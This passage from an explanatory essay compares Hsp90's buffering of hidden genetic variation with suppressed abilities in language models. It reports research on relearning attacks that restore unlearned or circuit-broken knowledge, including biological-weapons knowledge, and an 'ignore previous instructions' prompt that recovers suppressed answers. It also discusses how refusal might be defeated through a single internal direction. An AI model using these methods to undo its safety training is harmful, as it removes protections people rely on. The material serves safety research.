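Jain and colleagues also worked with small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained them to write twists again. A control model had never seen twists in pretraining. The fairest comparison uses a fine-tuning method that brought the share of stories with a twist down to 12%, matching the control. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% or 44%, depending on the step size used for fine-tuning, compared with 31% in the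 control. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so they probably come from small samples of stories. In several other runs, half or more of the stories still contained twists after fine-tuning, so little of the behaviour was hidden.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied the language model GPT-2 medium. They first located sets of weights, which they call toxic vectors, that make swearing and insults more probable when active. They then applied direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more probable and the other less so. Each pair contained a harmless and a toxic continuation of the same sentence. They used GPT-2 to help create 24,576 pairs, and training finished after about 6,000 of them.

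Fine-tuning lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The weights had hardly changed, and the toxic vectors were practically the same as before, but small changes spread across many layers now kept those vectors from becoming active. When Lee, Bai and colleagues made the weights that activate just seven of the vectors ten times larger, the score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. They conclude that fine-tuning had bypassed the model's toxic capabilities without removing them. The unchanged vectors support this more directly than the restored score does, since strengthening toxic vectors might make any model more abusive.

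GPT-2 is old and small, and its developers did not build it for conversation. Lee, Bai and colleagues also suspect that the result depends on a term in the training loss that discourages the model from straying far from its original behaviour. Fine-tuning without that term might change the weights more.

### Unlearning and relearning

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular ability while preserving the others. Researchers often test it with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the model on the forbidden material and measure how fast the ability returns. A capable model might learn the material quickly even if it had never seen it, so researchers need to compare its relearning speed with how fast a model that never learned the material picks it up.

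In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison directly. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The English-only model, which they call the oracle, shows what perfect unlearning of Korean would look like. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly.

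Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a third network, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way. All three models then behaved alike. But when the researchers trained each one on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. A parallel experiment with multiplication and division as the forbidden skills gave the same pattern.

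The two imitators differed only in their starting weights, so traces of the earlier training must explain the faster relearning. The imitators resemble the toy model's two networks, which had identical outputs but different content. This result is also harder to dismiss than the story experiment, because the models matched on the forbidden material before relearning began. It doesn't show what form the traces take. They could be nearly complete knowledge of Korean behind a gate, or internal features that only make Korean easier to learn.

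Some methods hide an ability with an instruction, without changing the weights. *DUET* (2026) used such an instruction to stop a model from answering questions about Harry Potter, then trained the instructed behaviour into the weights of a student model. On 500 questions, the original model scored 39.99 and the instructed model 4.52, where a higher score means that the model reveals more. A prompt telling the model to ignore previous instructions raised the instructed model's score to 37.62, but raised the student's only from 5.98 to 7.27.

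So how developers suppress a behaviour can affect how easily it is released, even if it looks equally absent beforehand. But this attack changed only the prompt. The bilingual model relearned quickly, which suggests that knowledge could remain in weights trained this way and return under further fine-tuning.

### Leaving the text out of pretraining

If hidden behaviour comes from pretraining text, removing that text should prevent it from forming. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version of their filter discarded every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used the same rule in the main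 stage, but in the final stage it passed such documents to a small classifier, which kept many harmless ones.

The questions covered harmless biology used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They came from a multiple-choice test on which picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading them. They also used a version in which the model judges each answer separately and can't compare the choices. Filtering reduced scores on that version to about chance, with no apparent loss of general ability.

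For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took a model trained on unfiltered text and applied circuit breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text. Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well until the researchers tried to undo them by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden topics, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier researchers had consistently undone such added safeguards within several hundred steps.

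Fine-tuning on the forbidden text can teach a model new facts as well as bring back old ones. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contained little that would help with the questions. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the biological knowledge came back, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The knowledge must therefore have survived in the circuit-broken models' weights. Like the toy network retrained on one input, these models recovered much more than the new training contained.

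This is the clearest support for the network version of premise 1. It shows that a model can retain knowledge it no longer displays, and that the knowledge came from identifiable pretraining text. A developer can also train a second model of the same design without the suspected source and compare the two, which is nearly impossible in flies.

Filtering can keep a model from learning facts in training, but it doesn't stop the model from using them when they appear in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so the two methods complemented each other, but fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage defeated every defence the researchers tested. Filtering may also suit facts better than behaviours such as flattery or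 deception. A model probably needs many examples of deception to understand people, so removing them all would also remove useful knowledge.

A higher score did not always mean that old knowledge had returned. An attack that altered the models' internal activations substantially raised even the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not when the models had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data did not improve on filtering and often raised the scores, perhaps because the documents steered the models towards such tricks.

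### Training that does erase

Fine-tuning can damage old abilities as well as hide them. Researchers have long known that a network trained on one task and then another may become very bad at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. We can't tell from poor performance alone whether the old ability is gone, as the counting experiments showed, but some evidence points to real loss.

Step size matters in both the toy model and the counting experiments. The difference $h^2 - s^2$ stays constant only if the steps are extremely small. From $s=1$ and $h=3$, steps of size 0.1 leave the content at 2.70, and steps of size 0.2 leave it at 2.09. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining step size. Their probes became clearly worse at recovering the old count only at the larger step size, and only when pretraining had included little practice with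 "b". In a related network that they had built by hand, the larger step size also shifted attention away from the old letter, provided the fine-tuning strings did not offer the shortcut. Their finding that fine-tuning rarely changes the underlying skill therefore applies mainly to fine-tuning with small steps, which is common but not universal.

Training a new network from random weights removes unwanted abilities much more reliably than unlearning alone. In distillation, a student network is trained to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. Lee, Foote and colleagues distilled models that had undergone ordinary unlearning into students with random weights. The students kept the wanted abilities but relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than their teachers did, sometimes almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them. Because a student learns from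 its teacher's outputs, it doesn't pick up most of the abilities that those outputs don't reveal.

How well this method worked depended on the teacher, the unlearned model being distilled. One unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the forbidden multiplication and division. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distilling that model protected less well against relearning. Unlearning followed by distillation is still attractive to developers because it requires far less labelling than filtering. Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed the forbidden ability with labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, then distilled on unlabelled text.

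Full distillation is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a list of random numbers, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the result is a new random network. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. Greater damage made relearning slower but the repair more costly. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ gave some protection, while the arithmetic skills needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

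The random numbers mattered less than the shrinking, and the method could work without them. The shrinking is similar to applying the toy model's weight decay all at once. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and no noise, hidden content of 2.83 would drop to 1.13, and training the network to copy an output of zero would not rebuild it. Content that the wanted abilities also need would grow back during the repair, which may be one reason some cases needed more damage than others.

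Lee, Foote and colleagues compared UNDO with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss surface. The protection from sharpness-aware minimization weakened considerably under longer relearning attacks. These attacks follow a gradient instead of changing the weights at random.

UNDO worked less well on a larger model, Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, from which the team tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The knowledge came back more slowly than after ordinary unlearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on a broad test of general knowledge. Other methods had similar trade-offs between safety and ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute the lower score to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining.

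## Chaperone proteins and learned suppression circuits

The relearning and filtering experiments suggest that a fine-tuned model can keep an ability it no longer shows. Premises 2 and 3 are the stronger claims that some mechanism in the model hides the ability, much as Hsp90 hides genetic differences in flies, and that stress or novelty can disable that mechanism. Biochemists know a good deal about how Hsp90 works and how cells run short of it. Interpretability researchers have found components of language models that suppress particular outputs, but these components work very differently from Hsp90 and fail for different reasons.

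### How Hsp90 keeps unstable proteins working

Hsp90 molecules work in pairs, joined at one end. Each has a middle section that holds the client protein and a pocket for ATP, the molecule that powers much of a cell's chemistry. In *Hsp90*, Somogyvári, Khatatneh and Sőti (2022) describe how the pair works. Another chaperone, Hsp70, binds the client first and passes it to Hsp90. ATP then enters the pockets of Hsp90 and the pair closes. When Hsp90 breaks down the ATP, it releases the folded client and reopens. Geldanamycin, the drug from the fly experiments, occupies the ATP pocket and stops this cycle. *Beyond Folding* adds that client proteins called kinases then become unstable and the cell destroys them.

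*Organismal Roles of Hsp90* reports more than 300 confirmed Hsp90 clients, which make up at least 5% of the proteins in yeast. Somogyvári and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of human kinases depend on Hsp90. Kinases switch other proteins on or off, so a shortage of Hsp90 can affect many parts of the body.

Hsp70 recognises a particular kind of exposed stretch in its clients. Biochemists have found no such common feature among the clients of Hsp90, but many of them are unstable. *Structural dynamics of RAF1-HSP90-CDC37 and HSP90 complexes reveal asymmetric client interactions* gives the example of three closely related kinases. Hsp90 binds ARAF strongly, RAF1 less strongly and BRAF hardly at all, although the relevant parts of the three have similar sequences. A mutation that makes a protein less stable can therefore make it more dependent on Hsp90.

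In Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that makes cancer more likely, Hsp90 can hide a mutation by helping the faulty protein do its normal job. Mutations in the gene *FANCA* can cause the disease, because cells need the FANCA protein to maintain their DNA. *Organismal Roles of Hsp90* reports that some of the milder mutant proteins still work while Hsp90 binds them. When Hsp90 is impaired, these proteins become unstable and DNA damage harms the cells more easily.

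### When damaged proteins use up the supply

One chaperone serves many client proteins, so they compete for it. Suppose a cell has 100 units of Hsp90 and the clients need 80. If heat damages other proteins that need another 60, total demand rises to 140. If the proteins share the supply in proportion to their needs, each client gets 100/140, or 71%, of what it needs. A mutation that halves the supply has a similar effect without heat, because each client gets 50/80, or 63%. Real clients differ in stability, so some would fail well before others.

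In *Destabilizing Protein Polymorphisms in the Genetic Background Direct Phenotypic Expression* (2009), Gidalevitz, Krupinski and colleagues tested the effect of extra damaged protein. They made *C. elegans* worms produce human SOD1 in their muscles. Mutant forms of this protein cause some inherited cases of the nerve disease ALS. The three mutant forms formed clumps in the worms but did little harm. At most 8% of offspring died as embryos or hatched as deformed larvae that stopped growing.

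They then combined each form with a mutation that makes the muscle protein paramyosin unstable. This mutation alone causes the same defects in all the offspring at 25 °C, but in only 7% at 15 °C. Adding mutant SOD1 raised the share affected at 15 °C to between 34% and 55%, while normal SOD1 had no such effect. When the researchers used an unstable form of a different muscle protein, UNC-45, the same SOD1 mutants instead caused egg-laying and reproductive problems in 55% to 81% of worms.

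So the type of defect depended on which weak protein the worm already had, just as the deformities of Rutherford and Lindquist's flies depended on the strain. This is good evidence that a load of damaged protein can expose mutations that had almost no effect before. But the evidence concerns the folding machinery as a whole, and the experiment did not measure how much Hsp90 or any other chaperone was free.

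Cells also respond to a shortage of chaperones by making more. In an unstressed cell, Hsp90 and Hsp70 keep a protein called HSF1 inactive. Damaged proteins draw these chaperones away, which frees HSF1 to switch on the chaperone genes. When there are enough chaperones again, they bind HSF1 and production falls. Client proteins therefore lack chaperones only if stress raises demand faster than this response raises supply.

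How much Hsp90 an organism can spare depends on the species. *Translational reprogramming in response to accumulating stressors ensures critical threshold levels* (Bhattacharya, Maiti and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that budding yeast can grow normally at a slightly reduced temperature with only 5% of its usual Hsp90. Bhattacharya and colleagues bred mice with only one of the usual four copies of the Hsp90 genes. Most of the embryos died, and the few survivors made more Hsp90 from the remaining copy. They conclude that mammals need 50–70% of the normal amount to live. A disturbance that leaves yeast unaffected could therefore kill a mouse, so premise 3 needs to specify how large the stress is, even in biology.

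### New mutations as a rival explanation

Low Hsp90 could also produce abnormal flies by causing new mutations rather than exposing existing ones. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, short RNAs called piRNAs guide Piwi proteins, which silence transposons. *The Role of HSP90 in Preserving the Integrity of Genomes Against Transposons* explains that Hsp90 binds to Piwi and helps load the piRNAs onto it. Without enough Hsp90, transposons can become active and insert copies of themselves into other genes.

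Specchia, Piacentini and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2010. Their group describes the most direct evidence for it in *The “Special” crystal-Stellate System in Drosophila melanogaster*. They picked an abnormal fly from a stock with defective Hsp90 that resembled carriers of the known mutation *Scutoid*, and found that a transposon had inserted itself into the fly's *noc* gene. One fly can't show how common such insertions are among abnormal flies, and the group claims only that transposons partly explain the abnormalities. *Silencing of Transposable Elements by piRNAs in Drosophila* makes the much stronger claim that new insertions are a more likely cause than released variation.

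Siegal and Masel (2012) argue against that stronger view in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*. Rutherford and Lindquist's flies still had one normal copy of the Hsp90 gene, so they had lost about half of its activity, whereas activating transposons seems to take a much larger loss. Siegal and Masel support this with an experiment in which mothers with one defective copy of the *piwi* gene had far more offspring with eye outgrowths than usual but showed no extra transposon activity. Applying that result to flies with half the normal Hsp90 activity is a reasonable inference, but still an inference.

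A natural variant halves Hsp90 production in the wild flies that carry it. Chen and Wagner found that inbreeding harmed these flies faster than it harmed flies without the variant. They had first crossed the two kinds of fly repeatedly, which spread any new insertions evenly between them. The difference therefore probably came from older mutations that the low-Hsp90 flies were less able to tolerate.

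Random insertions also can't easily explain why the same deformity recurs in the same strain. The heat-shock experiment by Sabarís and colleagues likewise pointed to preexisting alleles rather than new insertions. Released variation therefore better explains most of the deformities, although new mutations may account for some.

The flies' relevance to networks depends on which explanation is correct. A new insertion changes the genotype, so it corresponds to a change in a network's weights, whereas an unusual prompt leaves the weights unchanged. If all the abnormal flies had new mutations, they would provide no biological support for the claim that a strange input can bring out behaviour that was already in the model.

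### An attention head that cancels copied words

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns attention weights that sum to 1 across that token and the earlier ones, then uses them to mix information from those tokens and adds the result to the token's representation. The network finally gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and raising a token's logit makes that token more probable.

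McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one attention head of the language model GPT-2 Small in *Copy Suppression*. If a text begins "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has already appeared. The head then attends mostly to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more probable. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

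They first examined the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token made that same token one of the ten whose logits fell most. They then removed everything the head does apart from copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text. To measure how much of the head's effect remained, they used

$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}}$$

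Here $\bar D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average difference from the intact model's predictions when the head keeps only copy suppression, and $\bar D_{\text{removed}}$ is the average difference when the head's direct effect on the output is replaced by its average. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for most of what the head does.

The head can also suppress a correct answer. If a text introduces John and Mary and continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "John". But "John" has already appeared, so the head lowers its logit. The head still improves the model's predictions over ordinary text overall, because unwanted copying is common there. McDougall and colleagues don't know why language models develop such heads, and they can't predict exactly how strongly the head will act on a given text.

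### Suppression that develops after the copying

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced how suppression develops in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The test sentences named two people, one of them twice, and the correct continuation was the other name. Early in training, the models became worse at this task. After 2,000 steps, a model with 160 million weights preferred the correct name in only 32% of sentences, though its general ability to predict text was still improving. Its accuracy later rose to nearly 100%.

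At the low point, a set of attention heads was copying the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with their averages on sentences without a repeated name, which shifted the model towards the correct name. When they changed only the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads pushed the model towards the substituted name instead. This is strong evidence that the heads copy names and do not just happen to favour the wrong answer.

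In the finished model, a different head suppresses the repeated name. It places 93% of its attention on the second mention and lowers that name's logit by about 6.2. At the low point, the same head placed less than 1% of its attention on the second mention and had almost no effect on the logit. Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. This raised accuracy from 32% to 69%. In two larger models, the same operation raised accuracy to 89% and 81%.

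The finished models depended much less on the head than this might suggest. Replacing its output with an average lowered accuracy only to 78% in the smallest model and to 90% and 99% in the larger ones. Disabling the main suppressor therefore brought back the early mistake in only a minority of sentences.

These experiments show that models learn suppression, but they don't show the kind of suppression that the safety argument needs. Both the copying and the suppressing heads developed in pretraining, and nobody trained the models to hide anything. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why the copying heads develop first. Suppression may become useful only when there is copying to suppress, or the order may depend on the training text.

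The most relevant evidence on preference training is the GPT-2 medium experiment described earlier, in which small changes across many layers kept the toxic vectors inactive. Copy suppression acts later, when an attention head cancels an unwanted prediction that has already formed.

Developers can also try to suppress a topic by instruction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that a model has to represent a concept to avoid it, so a model told not to mention knives might still be influenced by related ideas such as chopping. This possibility applies most naturally to suppression that acts late in the calculation. If the training in GPT-2 medium stopped the toxic vectors from becoming active, less unwanted activity was left to influence the rest of the calculation.

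### Helping a faulty part and blocking a working one

| | Hsp90 | Copy-suppression heads | Preference-trained GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the hidden part | Helps a faulty protein work | Cancel a working prediction | Keeps working toxic vectors inactive |
| Specificity | Hundreds of clients, many of them unstable | Nearly any word, but only one that is already in the text and that earlier layers predict | Toxic continuations like those in the training pairs |
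| Shared capacity that can run out | Yes | Attention is limited, but only within each step | None known |
| Shaped to suppress? | Probably not | Probably, because suppression improves prediction | Yes |
| What makes it fail | Too many damaged proteins, a drug or a mutation | The head does not attend to the copied word, or its weights change | Something activates the vectors anyway, or the weights change |

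The most important difference is in the first row. Hsp90 hides a mutation by reducing the harm it does to a protein, so the protein works less well when Hsp90 runs short. When a suppression circuit fails, a competent behaviour can appear, because the circuit was holding back something that already worked. The same difference explains why Hsp90 sometimes enlarges a mutation's effect, as *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich, 2016) discusses. A chaperone can help an altered protein have an effect it would not otherwise have.

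The difference in capacity matters for premise 3. In the worms, a misfolded protein exposed a weakness in an unrelated one because both needed the same folding machinery. The closest equivalent in a copy-suppression head is its limited attention. If two words in a text were equally strong candidates for suppression, each could get at most half of the head's attention. But the head's attention is recalculated for every token, so suppressing one word doesn't leave less attention for suppressing the next. A long text might still weaken suppression by spreading attention over more words.

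Researchers could test this with harmless text by making a model predict one, two or five copied words at the same point and measuring how much the head lowers each logit. If the reduction per word shrank as the number of words grew, the head would have a shared capacity in the same sense as Hsp90. If the head suppressed familiar words fully and missed only unusual ones, it would be failing to recognise those words. In that case, developers looking for hidden behaviour would learn more by varying the kind of input than by overloading the model.

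Hsp90 also differs from a learned suppressor in that it existed before the variation it hides. Somogyvári and colleagues note that it occurs in every major group of living things except archaea. It is therefore far older than the alleles it hides in any fly population, and those alleles accumulated under its protection. In the Pythia models, by contrast, the copying developed before the suppressor. The order is the same in fine-tuning, where developers try to suppress behaviour that pretraining has already produced.

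Every fly also inherits the same kind of buffer, whereas a network's suppression circuits form anew in each training run. Dahiya and Blondin found that different heads became the main suppressors in two separately trained GPT-2 models. Findings about disabling a circuit in one model may therefore not apply to another.

### Is self-repair a closer match?

Neural networks do have something that protects them from damage. When researchers remove an important component, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss. This is called self-repair. McDougall and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 Small with the sentence about John and Mary. Three heads normally copy the correct name to the output. After removing the effect of these heads, the researchers compared what each later head had contributed to the correct answer before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The share of the repair due to head $c$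 is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the later components. Two copy-suppression heads accounted for 39% of the repair. They normally lower the logit of the copied name, but once the copying stops, there is little left for them to suppress.

For example, suppose the copying heads add 3 to the correct name's logit and the suppressing heads subtract a third of whatever is copied. The net effect is 2. Removing the copying heads reduces it to 0, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. The same rule reduces ordinary variation. If the strength of copying varied from 3 to 6 between sentences, the net effect would vary only from 2 to 4. A suppressor that responds in proportion to its target is therefore also a buffer, much like the feedback in Nijhout's chemical network.

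Backup heads, by contrast, contribute little while the model is intact, but begin to do the job of other heads when those heads are removed. Like a chaperone, they keep the output nearly normal despite a faulty part. However, a chaperone helps the faulty part itself, whereas a backup head replaces it.

A better biological comparison is with genes that can partly replace one another. In *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Levy and Siegal (2008) analysed measurements of 4,718 yeast strains, each missing one gene. They estimated that more than 300 of these genes normally help keep cells alike, because cells missing one of them varied more in shape and structure. They attribute this to incomplete redundancy, meaning that other genes can do only some of a missing gene's work. The cells within each strain were almost genetically identical, so the experiment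 measured buffering against chance differences, not against hidden alleles.

Nerve cells compensate in a similar way. Niven (2004) explains in *Channelling Evolution* that when a nerve cell loses one kind of ion channel, a pore that lets charged particles through its membrane, it often changes the numbers of other channels. In flies' light-sensing cells, this restores much, but not all, of the lost function. A nerve cell needs time to make new channels, while backup heads respond within a single calculation, without any change to their weights.

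Niven also describes simulations by Bergman and Siegal of networks of ten interacting genes. Populations with one gene knocked out varied more than normal populations, although the simulation contained no chaperone. Buffering can therefore arise from the way many parts interact, so a language model could have buffering even if it has no chaperone-like component.

Self-repair is the closest match to a chaperone in what it protects against, but it offers little support for the safety argument because it mainly preserves abilities that the model already shows. If the backup heads also failed, the model would probably become worse at naming the right person rather than reveal an unwanted behaviour. Self-repair could even make an unwanted behaviour harder to remove, because backup components might restore it after a developer deletes the main ones.

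It also complicates experiments on suppression. When Dahiya and Blondin disabled the main suppressing head, other heads may have suppressed some of the copying instead. The modest loss of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the head was unimportant or that the copying had disappeared. To find out, researchers would have to disable the possible backups as well.

### What if one direction controls refusal?

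A defender of the analogy could reply that copying names is too narrow a task. A chat model refuses many kinds of request, and some researchers think that much of this behaviour depends on one shared feature in the model's internal activity. If so, a single mechanism would hold back many behaviours, as premise 4 requires, and would be much more like a general buffer.

Partway through its calculation, the model represents a request as a list of numbers $h$. A direction $r$ is another list of the same length, and the product $r\cdot h$ measures how much of that direction the request contains. Suppose the model refuses whenever $r\cdot h$ exceeds 1.5. Requests about different forbidden subjects could all push $r\cdot h$ above 1.5. Changing the weights so that $r$ no longer affected the output could then release all the behaviours that refusal had suppressed.

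This reply makes a shared failure plausible, but the mechanism still differs from Hsp90's. If two forbidden subjects each add 2 to $r\cdot h$, a request containing both scores 4 and passes the threshold more easily. Adding forbidden subjects therefore strengthens refusal, whereas adding damaged protein leaves less Hsp90 for each client. To prevent refusal, an unusual input would have to keep $r\cdot h$ low, either because the model fails to recognise the subject or because something else in the input lowers the value. In the first case, the model might still refuse every other forbidden subject. The second case is more like the failure of a general buffer, because many refusals could fail at once.

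## Whether a release shows that something was hiding the variation

If a single strange input made many refusals fail together, that would not by itself show that one mechanism had been holding all the behaviours back. Since Waddington's heat shocks, biologists who disturb something and see new variation have often inferred that whatever they disturbed had been suppressing it. Hermisson and Wagner (2004), in *The Population Genetic Theory of Hidden Variation and Genetic Robustness*, showed that this inference is invalid, and experiments on yeast have since shown that it can be wrong about Hsp90.

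### Release without a buffer

Normal mice nearly always have 18 or 19 secondary vibrissae, a set of whiskers, on each side of the snout. Paaby and Gibson report that mice with the *Tabby* mutation have fewer on average, with a range of 12 to 20. The traditional explanation is that normal development buffers the number of whiskers and the mutation disrupts this buffering.

Hermisson and Wagner found that release can happen without a buffer, as long as the effect of a genetic difference depends on the animal's other genes or its surroundings.

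Suppose every genotype has a trait value $z$ under normal conditions and another value $z'$ under disturbed conditions. Among newly formed genotypes, both values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They are also independent, so $z$ gives no information about $z'$. The best value is 0, and under normal conditions selection removes every genotype more than 0.5 away from it. About 38% survive, and the variance of $z$ among them is

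$$1 - \frac{2a\,\varphi(a)}{2\Phi(a)-1} = 1 - \frac{0.352}{0.383} \approx 0.08 \qquad (a = 0.5)$$

where $\varphi(a)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $a$ and $\Phi(a)$ is the share of the curve below $a$. Selection never acted on $z'$, so its variance among the survivors is still 1. When conditions change, the variance of the trait rises about twelvefold.

New genotypes vary just as much under normal conditions as under disturbed ones, so nothing was buffering the trait. If the population had lived under the disturbed conditions instead, returning it to normal conditions would have released the variation.

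The disturbed state can even be the more robust one. If new genotypes had a variance of only 0.5 under disturbed conditions, the disturbance would still raise the variance among survivors from 0.08 to 0.5. The variance can also rise when a genotype's values with and without the disturbance are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance after the disturbance is $0.81 \times 0.08 + 0.19 \approx 0.26$, about three times what it was.

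Paaby and Rockman (2014), in *Cryptic genetic variation*, write that hidden variation could in theory be a store of useful material or a pool of harmful alleles "in need of constant suppression". In the example, 62% of the surviving genotypes would be too far from the best value after the disturbance, so most of the hidden variation would be harmful then. But it needs no suppression, because it does no harm under the conditions the population lives in.

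### Why the older model missed this

The inference substitutes one variance for another. Robustness to mutation concerns $V_M$, the variance that new mutations would add, but the classic experiments measured $V_G$, the variance among genotypes that had already been under selection. Hermisson and Wagner explain in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness* that this biases the comparison, because selection has reduced $V_G$ over many generations under the old conditions but has had no time to do so under the new ones.

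Biologists commonly analysed these experiments with a model by Rendel, in which an animal's trait depends on a single underlying quantity. The threshold model of the crossveinless wing and the earlier example where each animal's trait was $z = bg$ are both of this kind. In such a model, a disturbance either enlarges all genetic effects or shrinks them all, so an increase in variation does mean that buffering has weakened.

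This no longer follows if the trait depends on two underlying quantities. Hermisson and Wagner picture them as the two directions on a map whose contour lines join points with the same trait value. Selection gathers the population along the contour of the best value. A disturbance moves the population to another part of the map, where the contours may run across it instead of along it. The population then spans more contours, so the trait varies more, even if the slope there is gentler.

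The necessary interactions between genes and conditions seem to be common. In *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation*, Zan and Carlborg (2020) reanalysed measurements of 4,390 yeast strains from a cross, grown on 20 media. They focused on 130 places in the genome where genetic differences affected growth. The interactions among these differences changed with the medium, which altered both the effect of each difference and the amount of visible genetic variance.

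According to *conditional neutrality* (2010), a reader's notes on the 2004 paper, Hermisson and Wagner's result also explains why knocking out almost any gene in a simulated network tends to reveal hidden variation. This happened in Bergman and Siegal's simulations, described earlier, without any chaperone. The extra variation they found therefore doesn't prove that the intact networks were buffering anything.

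### Yeast with and without HTZ1

Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness*, make the argument with two versions of one gene, X1 and X2. Suppose 60 of 100 possible mutations are harmless in animals with X1, and 60 are harmless in animals with X2, but only 40 are harmless in both. A population with X1 collects the 60 mutations that are harmless with X1, and switching it to X2 exposes the 20 that are harmful with X2. Switching a population from X2 to X1 also exposes 20. Each version would look like a capacitor in its own population, although they protect against mutations equally well.

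To compare the two versions fairly, researchers need mutations that selection has not sorted. When Hermisson and Wagner wrote their chapter, they knew of no data that allowed such a comparison between genetic backgrounds. Researchers can get such mutations in yeast through a mutation accumulation experiment, in which they start many separate lines from one ancestor and repeatedly restart each line from a single colony chosen at random. A harmful mutation is then almost as likely to persist as a harmless one, unless it stops the cells from growing.

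Richardson and colleagues used 79 lines that had accumulated mutations in this way for about 2,062 generations. They deleted the gene *HTZ1*, which makes one of the proteins that package DNA, from a copy of each line. This gave them 79 pairs in which both members had the same accumulated mutations. They chose *HTZ1* because it had stood out in Levy and Siegal's search for genes that keep nearly identical cells alike. They used software to measure the shapes of the cells and combined the measurements into 33 summary measures.

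Without *HTZ1*, cells of the same line varied more on all 33 measures, so the gene buffers chance differences among nearly identical cells. But the lines did not become more different from one another overall. Variation between lines clearly rose on four measures, clearly fell on five and did not clearly change on the other 24. The deletion affected different lines in different ways, so *HTZ1* interacts with many mutations without generally reducing their effects.

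This is some evidence against the theory that protection against mutations evolves as a by-product of protection against the environment. But Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, used data on mutations in all of yeast's nonessential genes and found that genes that protect against environmental or chance disturbances also buffer genetic changes about equally well. The results may conflict because Lehner's data come from inactivating whole genes, which is a more drastic change than most mutations in the accumulation lines. The experiment on *HTZ1* tests the effect of ordinary new mutations more directly, but only for one gene.

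### Hsp90 and mutations that selection has not sorted

In *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (2016), Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues describe a similar test of Hsp90 using 94 lines from the same accumulation experiment. Each line had on average about four single-letter mutations, which showed no sign of selection, and a larger number of changes in repetitive DNA.

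The researchers grew every line with and without geldanamycin, at a dose that hardly slowed its growth. They photographed stained cells and measured 132 features, such as the angle of the bud from which a daughter cell forms, then reduced these to 29 summary measures. The drug's effect differed between lines on 27 of the 29, so Hsp90 influences the effects of many new mutations.

Blocking Hsp90 made the lines significantly more alike on seven of the 29 measures and significantly less alike on none. Over all 29 measures, variation between lines tended to fall. If Hsp90 buffered most of these mutations, blocking it should have made the lines less alike. In the terms used for single alleles, Hsp90 potentiated new mutations more than it buffered them.

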